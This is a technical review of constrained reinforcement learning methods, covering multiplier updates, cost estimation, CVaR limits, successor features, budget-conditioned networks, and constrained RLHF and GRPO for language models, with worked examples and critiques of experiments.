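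Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a live advertising platform, where it set bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, and it had to maximise total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. Each week, CAL brought in between 1.5 and 3.5 times as much as the next best algorithm, and it had the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks. Its violation rate fell from 30.6% to 17.3%, which is still high. The experiment also tests the cost estimate less directly, because the constraint is a ratio and Wu and colleagues had to rewrite the multiplier update to fit it.

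### Which data should the multiplier update use?

Even a perfect cost estimator can lead to a wrong multiplier if the algorithm evaluates it in the wrong states. CAL averages its cost estimate over states and actions from the whole replay buffer. This roughly fits the constraint Wu and colleagues define, which is an average over the states the policy visits. But a limit on an episode's cost applies from its first state, as Zhang and colleagues point out about earlier algorithms that average this way. Most states in a replay buffer come from later in an episode.

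This mismatch can make the cost look too low or too high. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. The cost from the start is 10, but the average remaining cost over the ten states is 5.5. With a budget of 7, λ would fall even though the agent is over budget by 3. Suppose instead that an episode has 20 steps and a single cost of 1 on the last one, with γ = 0.9. The discounted cost from the start is 0.14, but the average over all 20 states is 0.44. With a discounted budget of 0.2, λ would rise even though the agent is within budget.

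Old data adds a second mismatch, because many stored states are ones that only earlier policies visited. CAL also uses the stored actions, which the current policy might never choose.

Zhang and colleagues fix both problems with the First C Buffer, which stores only the first state of each episode. To update λ, the algorithm draws a batch of these states, uses the current policy to choose an action in each, and averages the estimated costs. Old entries stay useful because the policy normally doesn't affect where episodes start.

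Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithms with versions that averaged over the ordinary replay buffer instead of the First C Buffer. In those versions, the agent stayed far below the cost limit on the two-legged Walker2d and far exceeded it on Swimmer. These opposite errors are consistent with the two examples, though the test covers only two tasks.

The First C Buffer can't correct errors in the cost estimator. If the estimated cost at the start is 4 and the true cost is 7, λ still falls. Starting states may also be hard to estimate, since the estimator has to predict the cost of the whole episode and errors can build up through every later bootstrap target.

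The designer must also express the estimate and the budget in the same units. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost that adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps gives a discounted cost of about 2.5. If the same total came in the first few steps, the discounted cost would be close to 25, so no single conversion is right for both cases.

Measuring recent costs directly avoids the estimator's errors and the problem of units. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this for video-game characters by counting how often an unwanted event occurs in the latest transitions. If the limit for standing in lava is 1% of the time, the algorithm compares the observed rate with 1%. It uses the critics, which have their own discount factor, only to improve the policy.

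An off-policy agent normally changes its policy after every step, so it has hardly any data from the current one. Freezing the policy to collect a large batch would slow learning. In the paper's smaller environment, the policy changes every 200 transitions and the multipliers change every 2,000, based on only the latest 2,000 transitions. The data for each multiplier update therefore come from about ten successive policies. In preliminary experiments, the multipliers overshot significantly when they were updated frequently on a large set of older transitions. In the larger environment, the multipliers change at every step, based on the latest 5,000 transitions, but with a learning rate 600 times smaller.

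A simple model shows why old data causes overshoot. In the earlier model of oscillation, λ responds to the current excess cost, and the swings have a constant size. If λ responds to the excess from τ time units ago, the equation for the excess x becomes approximately

d²x/dt² = −ηx + ητ·dx/dt.

The last term acts as negative damping, so the oscillations grow. With η = 0.01 and a delay of one time unit, each cycle is about 37% larger than the one before. A proportional term can cancel this growth if its gain is at least about ητ, so a longer delay requires a larger gain or a smaller η.

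Using only recent data reduces the delay but makes the measurement noisier. If an agent is in lava 1% of the time, 2,000 independent transitions would give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if each visit to the lava lasts ten steps, the same number of transitions contains only about two visits, and the standard error is about 0.7 points.

Noise looks even worse when the limit is very low. Schmidt and colleagues allowed their simulated car one crash per thousand trips. A car that crashes at exactly this rate has a 90% chance of no crash in 100 trips, and a single crash in that batch looks like ten times the limit. With η = 1, λ would fall by 0.001 after most batches and occasionally rise by 0.009 or more. These changes average out to zero, as they should, whereas an estimator's bias pushes λ in the same direction at every update.

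This makes noise easier to tolerate than bias if λ moves slowly. Noise does more harm when λ is near zero, because the floor on λ blocks decreases but not increases. It also does more harm with a proportional term, which passes each noisy measurement straight to the policy.

Measured costs therefore seem the better default for the multiplier when episodes are plentiful, as they are in most simulations. Tessler and colleagues and Stooke and colleagues already use them. The case for an estimator is stronger when data are scarce. CAL's running robot trained for 100,000 steps, or only 100 episodes of the usual 1,000 steps. A designer could then update λ from the First C Buffer and use the few measured episode costs to check the estimate for bias.

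### When the limit applies to the worst episodes

Using the cost estimate to set the multiplier is harder when the constraint limits rare, very high-cost episodes. Such a limit can be placed on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, or the worst 10% when α = 0.10.

Cheng starts from a 2014 algorithm by Borkar and Jain that updates its value tables fastest, a threshold β more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The threshold β is the cost exceeded by the worst 10% of episodes. In Cheng's corrected version, the cost table uses the costs described earlier, weighted by the probability of ending above β and divided by α. The table's value at the start of an episode should then equal the CVaR, so it seems natural to compare that value with the budget.

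However, the division by α magnifies small errors. Suppose the estimated probability of ending above β is 0.08 when it should be 0.10. The table then includes the costs of only 8% of episodes but still divides by 0.10. The missing 2% had costs of about β, so the result is too low by 0.02β/0.10. In general, Cheng proves that an error of δ in the probability causes an error of

(β/α) × δ

in the cost estimate. At the reported setting, β is about 1.44 and α is 0.10, so the factor is about 14. The error of 0.02 lowers the cost estimate by 0.29, or 18% of the budget of 1.60.

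The problem gets worse for rarer events. In 45 runs with a single agent, Cheng compared the table's starting value with the exact formula's prediction. The median difference was 16% at α = 0.20, 29% at α = 0.10 and 65% at α = 0.05.

Cheng therefore uses the cost table only to rank actions. A rolling buffer holds the total costs of the latest 8,000 episodes, and at α = 0.10 the algorithm updates λ using the average of the 800 highest totals. This average has sampling noise, but errors in the probability table don't affect it directly.

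In one test, λ averaged 77.1 with the buffer and 0.16 with the cost table, so the agent with the cost table almost ignored its constraint. The ratio of 481 is a poor guide to typical performance because Cheng held β too high in this test, which by the formula makes the cost table's estimate consistently too low. The ratio is also large because 0.16 is so close to zero.

The buffer also adds a delay. λ changes every five episodes, so it changes 1,600 times before the buffer has replaced all its contents. Cheng limits the size of each change and caps λ at 200, among other safeguards.

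The main experiment simulates taxis on a three-lane road. Each taxi makes 12 decisions to move up, move down or stay. The centre lane gives the highest reward but includes a hazardous stretch, and changing lane also has a cost. A single learner controls all the taxis, with a shared CVaR budget of 1.60 per taxi. Cheng chose the settings with one taxi and reused them with two and three taxis, doing five runs of at most 6 million episodes with each number of taxis. A run passed if its costs, multiplier and value tables met five conditions, one of which allowed the CVaR to be up to 5% over budget.

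| | One taxi | Two taxis | Three taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Median episodes needed | 360,000 | 720,000 | – |
| Median final λ | 53.6 | 88.8 | 200 (the cap) |
| CVaR in the buffer, relative to budget | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| CVaR without exploration, relative to budget | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

With three taxis, the multiplier λ reached its cap after about 500,000 episodes and stayed there in every run. The cost in the buffer remained 16% over budget, so the update would have kept raising λ without the cap. The value tables hadn't converged either, with errors about five times the allowed level.

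Yet without exploration, the same learner was only 4% over budget. During training, each taxi picks a random action 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one taxi departs from its preferred action at a given step rises from 3.3% with one taxi to 9.7% with three. Some of the excess in the buffer may come from this exploration, and a higher λ can offset it only by making the preferred actions more cautious than the budget requires. The buffer may also have held outdated costs from earlier policies, and Cheng's experiment can't separate the two causes.

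Cheng attributes the stall mainly to controlling all the taxis with one table. There are 9 combinations of lane and action for one taxi, 81 for two and 729 for three. The table also separates entries by time and accumulated cost, so most entries get too few visits. Adding taxis also makes the total cost vary more, which makes the multiplier's signal noisier. Cheng suggests giving each taxi its own share of the risk and its own cost signal, but leaves that for future work.

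The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that settings chosen for one taxi failed with three within 6 million episodes. Cheng argues that more training with the same table wouldn't help, but no run went further. The thesis covers only tables. A neural network might handle many combinations better because it can generalise between them, or worse because its errors spread. Borkar and Jain proved that their original algorithm converges, but their proof doesn't directly apply to Cheng's changes, and the thesis has no convergence proof for the full system.

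## Can the estimators adapt to a new multiplier or cost without relearning?

Separate estimators can use a new multiplier λ immediately, but they have to relearn their values if it changes the agent's behaviour. The cost estimator Q_C also has to be relearned if the costs change, for example when someone moves an obstacle. Successor features reduce the work of adapting to changed costs. Value networks that receive the multiplier or the budget as an input can learn in advance how behaviour should change with it.

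### Successor features

Reward and cost often depend on a few facts about each step, such as whether the agent has reached its goal or which area it is in. Call these numbers the features φ(s, a), and suppose that reward and cost are both weighted sums of them:

r = φ · w_r and c = φ · w_c,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The discounted reward on one trip is then φ₀·w_r + γφ₁·w_r + γ²φ₂·w_r + … Every term contains the same weights, so they come out of the sum. Averaging over the trips that the policy might produce gives

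Q_R(s, a) = M(s, a) · w_r and Q_C(s, a) = M(s, a) · w_c,

where M(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues called M the successor features, after Dayan's successor representation of 1993, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state. M obeys the same recursive equation as a value, so the agent can learn it by bootstrapping, with φ(s, a) + γM(s′, a′) as the target. Fitting the weights is ordinary regression on observed rewards and costs and involves no bootstrapping.

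Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and each step in zone A has a cost of 1. It can go left or right. Without discounting, the successor features are:

| | Goal reached | Steps | Steps in zone A | Steps in zone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 30 | 0 | 2 |

The reward weights (1, −0.01, 0, 0) give Q_R = 0.8 for left and 0.7 for right. The cost weights (0, 0, 1, 0) give Q_C = 8 for left and 0 for right. At λ = 0, the robot goes left. At λ = 0.02, the combined scores are 0.64 for left and 0.70 for right, so it goes right. If the hazard then moves from zone A to zone B, the cost weights become (0, 0, 0, 1) and the scores become 0.80 for left and 0.66 for right, so the robot goes left again, with M unchanged throughout.

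When λ changes, this method is no better than separate estimators, which would also have switched at once. Separate estimators are the special case in which the only features are r and c, so that M is the pair (Q_R, Q_C). The method has an advantage when the hazard moves, because a cost network would have to spread the new costs backwards from zone B one backup at a time, whereas the regression only needs enough observed steps in each zone.

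Sharing M also makes some errors cancel. In an earlier example, every step had a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.01, and λ was 100. Independent errors of 2% in the two networks changed the score from its true value of 0 to 4. If both estimates share M and the only feature is "a step taken", the combined weight is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so the score is 0 however wrong M is.

M still depends on the policy. Suppose the robot could avoid zone A on the left route by walking four extra steps. At λ = 0 it has no reason to take the detour, so M records eight steps in the zone. At λ = 0.02, going left with the detour would be worth 0.76, more than the 0.70 for going right. But with the old M, the robot scores left at 0.64 and goes right until it has relearned M. Successor features therefore don't remove the error caused by changed behaviour. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for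 Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) likewise notes that one policy's successor features give that policy's value under any weights, but choosing well under new weights takes a set of policies.

The method also needs suitable features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) stresses that it approximates values well only if the reward is a linear combination of the features. A designer can always arrange this for a known reward by making the reward a feature, as Barreto and colleagues point out. Future costs are harder to prepare for. If the features had not distinguished zone A from zone B, no choice of cost weights could have given the two zones different costs.

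### SafeDSR and its single-network baseline

Girstl and colleagues brought successor features to constrained agents with an algorithm called SafeDSR. Its feature network turns a state and action into 128 numbers. Training has two parts:

- The feature network and the two sets of weights learn to predict observed rewards and costs. A further network has to reconstruct the state and action from the features, which discourages them from discarding information that may matter later. A fifth of each batch favours rare rewards and costs. The features freeze after 50,000 steps, but the weights keep learning.
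- The network for M learns from the bootstrap target, with the highest-scoring action at the current λ as a′. This is the shared next-action rule, so the target for M still moves when λ changes the preferred action.

The baseline is their version of SafeDQN, a single estimator trained on relabelled transitions, not the driving algorithm of the same name.

Both algorithms controlled an agent that walks through one, two or three rooms to a goal. It moves in four directions with slightly random step lengths, earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Each step in a marked area has a cost of 1, with a budget of 5 per episode. An episode ends at the goal or after 1,000 steps, though the agent can reach the goal in fewer than 100. After the first 100,000 steps, λ changes at the end of each episode by 0.001 times the excess cost. An episode with 105 steps in the marked area raises λ by 0.1, which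 is a large change for a single estimator because it adds a penalty to each such step equal to that of ten ordinary steps.

Girstl and colleagues counted "safe goals", episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the budget. The table gives totals after 500,000 steps as interquartile means over ten runs (the average after removing the top and bottom quarters).

| Algorithm | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
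|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN (single network) | 8,164 | 98 | 0.2 |
| Best of 11 other algorithms | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

With costs, the single network did more than twice as well as SafeDSR in the one-room layout but almost completely failed in the three-room layout. Without costs, it reached the goal more often than SafeDSR in all three layouts, for example 7,518 times against 4,702 with three rooms. It therefore struggled only when there were costs and a changing λ, as the theory of target drift would predict.

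But SafeDSR trained much more than SafeDQN. It made ten updates per training step on batches of 256 transitions, while the settings for SafeDQN list batches of 128 and no repeated updates. SafeDSR therefore processed about 20 times as many sampled transitions. Its buffer also held 25,000 transitions, against 10,000 for SafeDQN. A lost agent fills the smaller buffer in ten episodes, so a rare success soon disappears from it.

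Girstl and colleagues describe the form of the value function as the main difference between the algorithms, which understates the other differences. They also report that SafeDQN became much safer in two rooms with more training, so the number of updates may well explain part of the gap between SafeDQN and SafeDSR. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the extra updates gave SafeDSR no lead in the rooms without costs. Those rooms are easier, though, and extra updates may matter less there.

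The test also lacks a version with separate reward and cost networks, so it can't show whether SafeDSR gained from sharing M or just from keeping λ out of the training signals.

Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR for this work and left the 11 other algorithms at their default settings. They suspect that many of those algorithms failed because they explored too little. SafeDSR and SafeDQN kept taking random actions 25% of the time, which made it easier to find a way round the marked area. Even SafeDSR was unreliable in three rooms, where its final episodes averaged a return of −2.7 and a cost of 5.8, slightly over budget.

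Scale is another limitation. The state here is only a position on a plane, and Girstl and colleagues expect that features in which reward and cost are linear will be hard to find in more complex environments. SafeDSR also has to compare every action, so continuous control would require adding an actor, which they leave to future work.

### Moving the costs after training

SafeDSR is mainly meant to adapt when the costs change. To test this, Girstl and colleagues trained it with a diamond-shaped costly area and then changed the map. In one test, the costly area became a large square that left only a narrow path along the top and bottom. In the other, the safe and costly areas swapped places, apart from small connections to the start and the goal.

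The agent's retraining had three stages. The first updated only the reward and cost weights, the second also let λ adjust, and the third retrained everything, including M. With the square, updating the weights alone was enough for the agent to start avoiding the new costly area. This is expected if M already covers routes that remain safe.

The swapped map is harder for the method in principle. M describes the futures of a policy that avoided the diamond, which is now the only safe area, so changing the weights isn't enough to evaluate a route through it. SafeDSR still found a workable path, but the benefit of each later stage varied. Retraining M usually helped when Girstl and colleagues had pretrained the feature network on random positions across the map. Without pretraining, it sometimes made performance worse, probably because the agent had no good features for places it had always avoided.

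Girstl and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could get such pretraining from pictures of the empty building. A robot that had to enter dangerous areas to collect the data would incur the costs it was meant to avoid. The experiment didn't compare SafeDSR with an agent that relearned its cost values, so it doesn't show how much time SafeDSR saves.

### Giving the network the multiplier

A value network can also take λ as an extra input, so that Q_R(s, a; λ) and Q_C(s, a; λ) estimate the reward and cost of the behaviour that is best at that λ. At the junction, separate estimators that had converged at λ = 20 stored only the reward and cost of crossing slowly, (0, 0). A network with λ as an input can also store the reward and cost of crossing fast, (10, 1). If λ falls to 2, the car immediately values the junction correctly at 10 − 2 × 1 = 8.

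The agent doesn't need separate trips for each multiplier, because a stored transition (s, a, r, c, s′) is equally valid for all of them. For each λ it wants to practise, it finds the next action a′ with the best combined score at that λ and computes

r + γ · Q_R(s′, a′; λ) and c + γ · Q_C(s′, a′; λ).

One recorded drive to the junction can thus teach the network the values (10, 1) at λ = 2 and (0, 0) at λ = 20. Each additional λ requires another calculation but no more driving.

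*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) trains on each sampled transition under two sets of weights, the current one and a random earlier one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) likens this to hindsight experience replay, which reuses old transitions to train for other goals. In the 2018 paper's main test, a mine cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights are the changing prices of the ores and fuel. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with a different best behaviour.

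Prices either jumped every 50,000 steps or moved steadily to a new random target over ten episodes. Abels and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best achievable value and what the agent earned, so lower is better. The table shows average regret over the last 250,000 steps of ten runs. The "diverse" buffer keeps some old episodes whose returns differ widely.

| Design | Jumps, ordinary buffer | Jumps, diverse buffer | Steady change, ordinary buffer |
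|---|---|---|---|
| Separate values, no weight input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| One combined value, weight input, earlier weights only | 0.302 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| Separate values, weight input, earlier weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Separate values, weight input, current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Separate values, weight input, both | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| A saved network for each useful policy | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 |

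The design in the top row works like the separate estimators of earlier sections, with a shared next-action rule. Adding the weights as an input and training it on both current and earlier weights cut its regret by a third to three quarters.

The two designs that train only with earlier weights provide one of the cleaner tests of a single combined value against a separate value for each signal. Separate values had lower regret in every column. A network with a single output has to learn how the value changes with the weights, whereas with separate values, part of that relationship is just multiplication. Separate values also give the network more to learn from each transition. However, the test had no budget to meet, and its weights changed at random, while a constrained agent's λ responds to the agent's own costs.

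Saving a network for each useful policy worked well when prices stayed the same for 50,000 steps, but it failed when they kept changing. No network then had time to learn accurate values, and the algorithm often kept old networks whose value estimates were too high. Since λ usually changes often and in small steps, a single network that takes λ as an input seems safer for a constrained agent.

### What the extra input costs

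A single network has to represent many behaviours, and it can forget those it is no longer trained on. After rare jumps in the weights, the network trained only on current weights did worse than one that didn't take the weights as input, unless it had the diverse buffer.

The data also have to cover those behaviours. If λ has been high for a long time, the buffer may contain hardly any fast crossings, and the network can't learn what a fast crossing earns by replaying slow ones at λ = 2. The diverse buffer helps by keeping or discarding whole episodes, so values can still spread from the end of a trip to its beginning. After jumps in λ, it reduced the best single network's regret from 0.184 to 0.068. It made little difference when λ changed steadily, because recent episodes already covered similar values of λ.

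A constrained agent also has a problem if λ rises above every value the network was trained on. The agent could train on multipliers above the current one, but its designer would have to guess how high λ might rise.

When computing a target for one set of weights, the algorithm in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) also considers the values learned for other weights. Suppose the network has learned (10, 1) for the junction at λ = 5 but still has (0, 0) at λ = 2. The method of Abels and colleagues would bootstrap from (0, 0) at λ = 2. Yang and colleagues' method would use (10, 1) instead, because it scores 10 − 2 × 1 = 8 at this λ, while (0, 0) scores 0.

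Each full round of such updates provably reduces the largest error in the combined score to at most γ times its previous size, as in ordinary Q-learning. In a Super Mario game with random weights, the algorithm did about twice as well as one that used only the values for the current weights. However, an exact search over all weights is infeasible, and comparing more candidates gives the agent more chances to pick an overestimate.

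Yang and colleagues' training loss gradually shifts from the separate values to the combined score alone. By the end, errors in Q_R and Q_C that cancel in the combined score at a given λ can go unpenalized. They don't affect the choice of action at that λ, but a constrained agent that used Q_C to update λ would also need to guard against them.

### Giving the network the budget

A designer usually knows the budget but not the right multiplier, so the budget may be a more natural input. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, use the budget as the input and need no multiplier when the agent acts. Their policy receives the state and the remaining budget, then chooses an action and the budget for the next step. One network outputs both Q_R and Q_C for each pair of action and next budget.

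The agent looks for the mixture of choices with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is within the budget. It never needs to mix more than two choices. Suppose a car has a budget of 0.1 and can either drive to the junction or take a bypass, which has a reward of 6 and no cost. The best mixture takes the bypass 90% of the time and otherwise drives to the junction with a next budget of 1, which allows a fast crossing with a reward of 10. The expected reward is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4.

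Carrara and colleagues tested the method on a dialogue system and on simulated driving, where the cost measured time in the oncoming lane. One trained model did almost as well as ten models trained with different fixed multipliers, and its results varied less between runs. In the driving task, however, the model underestimated costs. With a budget of zero, the car still spent roughly a tenth of the time in the oncoming lane (an average cost of about 0.1).

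Data coverage mattered here too. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe one, an agent that explored only for reward collected almost all its data in the risky corridor and then did badly on small budgets. When it started each exploratory trip with a random budget, it collected data from both corridors and did well across the range of budgets.

Finding the best mixture takes more computation than finding a maximum, because the agent has to compare every combination of action and next budget. With five actions and ten budget levels, that is 50 combinations for each training sample. The method also has no general convergence guarantee. Carrara and colleagues prove that one update can magnify a small difference in the values by any factor.

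A small error in estimated cost can cause a large error in expected reward. Suppose the budget is 0.001 and the only alternative to doing nothing is an action with a reward of 10. If the action's estimated cost is 0.001, the agent can always take it and expects a reward of 10. If the estimate is 0.002, the agent can take it only half the time and expects 5. Training nevertheless converged in the researchers' experiments, and they conjecture that it will when reward values change smoothly enough with cost.

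Later work applies budget inputs to learning from fixed datasets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports an average cost of 0.97 for one version of its method on a button-pressing task, but the spread is 1.33, so individual results can differ widely from the average.

### BECON: when the stated budget may be wrong

A network that takes the budget as an input can still act on the wrong budget if that input is late or noisy. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) addresses agents whose budget and preferences between several objectives drift during an episode. It infers both from recent steps and blends its estimates with the stated values, relying less on the estimates when they are uncertain. A longer history gives more evidence, but more of it is out of date. According to Bui and Huynh's analysis, the best history length is about a quarter as long if preferences drift eight times as fast.

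BECON's critics take the blended preferences and budget as inputs and output a separate value for each objective. A network outputs the multiplier, so it can change with the situation. During training, BECON uses the blended values stored with each transition and doesn't replay the transition under other values, so it trains only on combinations that occurred during data collection. Unlike the evolutionary method that also stored old multipliers, BECON at least gives its critics the context that each target belongs to.

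BECON predicts only the cost of the current step, not a long-run cost value, and compares it with a per-step limit. Its cost predictions therefore don't involve bootstrapping and can't suffer from target drift, but it can miss costs that an early choice makes unavoidable. Suppose crossing fast were the only way over the junction and the limit were 0.1. Driving to the junction has no immediate cost and a reward value of 10, against 6 for the bypass, so the car would go there and then have to break the limit. Bui and Huynh acknowledge that BECON doesn't handle budgets that accumulate over time.

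In tests on simulated robots and building control, BECON had better returns than four multi-objective algorithms when preferences and budgets were fixed, and better returns than three of them when both drifted. These results provide little evidence about how well it controls costs. The cost was 0.01 times the average squared action, so with actions between −1 and 1 it could not exceed the fixed budget of 0.01. Hopper allows larger actions, so its cost could. When budgets drifted, BECON never exceeded the limit, but neither did its competitors in 21 of 24 comparisons. Removing the penalty for cost barely changed average costs on several robots, and on a few it slightly lowered them.

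The algorithms differed more clearly under tighter limits. With a budget of 0.005, BECON had no violations in building control, while COLA, a competing algorithm, violated the limit every time. On a running robot with five objectives, the violation rates were 0% for BECON and 55% for COLA. However, trusting the inferred values too much was harmful. On the same robot, the version that gave them the greatest possible weight scored zero on the main measure of performance within the budget.

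## Are reward and cost values kept apart when language models are trained?

Developers can train a language model with the same reinforcement learning methods they use for a robot or a car. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. To limit harm, developers can also train a cost model that scores how harmful an answer is.

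A reward model scores a finished answer, while a value estimator predicts the final score partway through. A developer with separate reward and cost models can still combine their scores and train one critic on r − λc, so separate scoring models don't prevent target drift. Suppose a half-written answer has an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 2. When λ rises from 1 to 2, the answer's penalised value falls from 1 to −1, but the critic will at first still predict 1.

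### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) kept reward and cost separate in both the scores and the value estimates. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

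The cost model was trained on both the rankings and the safety labels, so a positive score means harmful and a negative score means safe. A model trained only on rankings has no meaningful zero point, because adding a constant to every score leaves the rankings unchanged. The multiplier's update compares the average cost with a fixed limit, which requires a meaningful zero.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues instead limited the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model can meet a limit on the average and still give harmful answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and a harmful one with a cost of +6 average −3, which meets the later limit.

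Both scores arrive at the last token. The algorithm, a version of PPO, estimates a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every token, which requires a value estimate for each signal. It then weights the cost advantage by λ and divides the total by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did. The appendix of *Safe RLHF* gives separate advantages, although the follow-up paper *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this kind of training as PPO with r − λc as a new reward, which would suggest a single critic.

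RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Dai and colleagues subtract half of this penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. They then subtract λ times the cost from the reward and divide the result by 1 + λ, which gives the penalty the same weight for every value of λ. In the video-game agents, the weight of the bonus for unpredictable actions varied with λ.

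The printed formula has a different flaw. PPO normally stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction, here 10%, in the desired direction. Dai and colleagues apply this limit to reward and cost separately, then reverse the sign of the cost part. As written, the formula does not limit changes that lower the cost, and it blocks the correction of large changes that raised it. Applying the limit after combining the reward and cost advantages would avoid this.

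The update to the multiplier λ uses a moving average of the cost model's scores for finished answers, not the cost critic's estimates. It changes the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive but makes it rise slowly when it is small. With the learning rate from the later rounds and an average cost 1 above the limit, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 12 to rise from 1 to 2.

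Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53% of its answers to the test prompts harmful at the start and 2.5% after three rounds of training. Human judges also found the answers more helpful. Each round added new prompts and preference data, so the multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement. In a more direct test, they compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none of the fixed weights balanced the two goals as well. They didn't test a changing multiplier with only one critic.

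### Several rewards, each with a limit

A constraint can also stop training from raising a reward so far that quality falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Raising either reward improved a separate evaluation score at first, but lowered it beyond a certain point. The researchers used these turning points as targets for the rewards and made staying close to the original model the main objective.

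Moskovitz and colleagues' algorithm has a value function for each reward and one for the main objective. It computes an advantage from each value function and combines the advantages using the current multipliers. They call the combined value "non-stationary", meaning that the target drifts.

The most successful version, ξ-PPO, requires each reward to equal its target. Its weights can be negative, so if a reward rises above its target, training pushes it back down. A second version, μ-PPO, only requires each reward to reach its target, and under it the intent reward continued past the turning point. Both scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, although Moskovitz and colleagues had used ten runs to tune those weights, the same number they used to find the targets. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when they trained three times longer than planned. Moving the targets 10% up or down made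 ξ-PPO worse.

Early value estimates were inaccurate enough to push the multipliers in the wrong direction, so Moskovitz and colleagues updated the multipliers using the rewards each reply actually received. They chose an evaluation score that combined text overlap with measures of variety because it showed overoptimisation, not because it predicted human ratings. As with *Safe RLHF*, the experiments support changing the weights but don't compare separate critics with a single one.

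### What came after

Researchers still use parts of both papers, though their language models are long outdated. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Dai and colleagues' method to models that also take images as input, and keeps the reward and cost advantages separate. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released in its experiments. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty, so a single critic would not have to adjust to a changing multiplier.

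Other methods need no critic. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO as solving the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

Separate value estimates can also be useful when a trained model generates answers. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses complete sampled answers to train a small critic with two outputs. One predicts whether a partial answer will end up safe, and the other predicts how well it will do the task. A search over possible continuations scores each one with the task prediction if the answer looks safe and with a fixed penalty if it doesn't. Because the critic learns the two predictions separately, the developer can change the penalty without retraining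 the critic.

### Training without a value network

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does reinforcement learning without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer.

With several signals, the developer can normalise their weighted sum or normalise each signal first and then add them. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one has 0 for both. The risky answer's advantage is then:

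| λ | Risky answer's weighted score | Advantage, sum normalised | Advantage, signals normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.71 | −0.07 |

With only two answers, normalising the sum keeps only which answer scored higher. A small change in λ, from 0.9 to 1.1, completely reverses the update. Separate normalisation shrinks the update as the two answers approach a tie.

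Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same loss of information in *GDPO* with two pass-or-fail rewards. When one of two answers fails both tests, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Their method normalises each reward separately, which gives 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. They also claim that it can distinguish three answers with equal totals when two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. With equal weights it can't, because each answer's two normalised scores sum to zero.

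Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because it changes the trade-off between reward and cost that λ is supposed to set. Suppose λ = 2 and the risky answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Its weighted score is 0, the same as the cautious answer's, but separate normalisation gives it an advantage of −0.71. *BalCapRL* (2026) presents distinguishing between such answers as a benefit, because the training signal retains more detail about each reward. But if λ sets the right trade-off, the two answers should have the same advantage.

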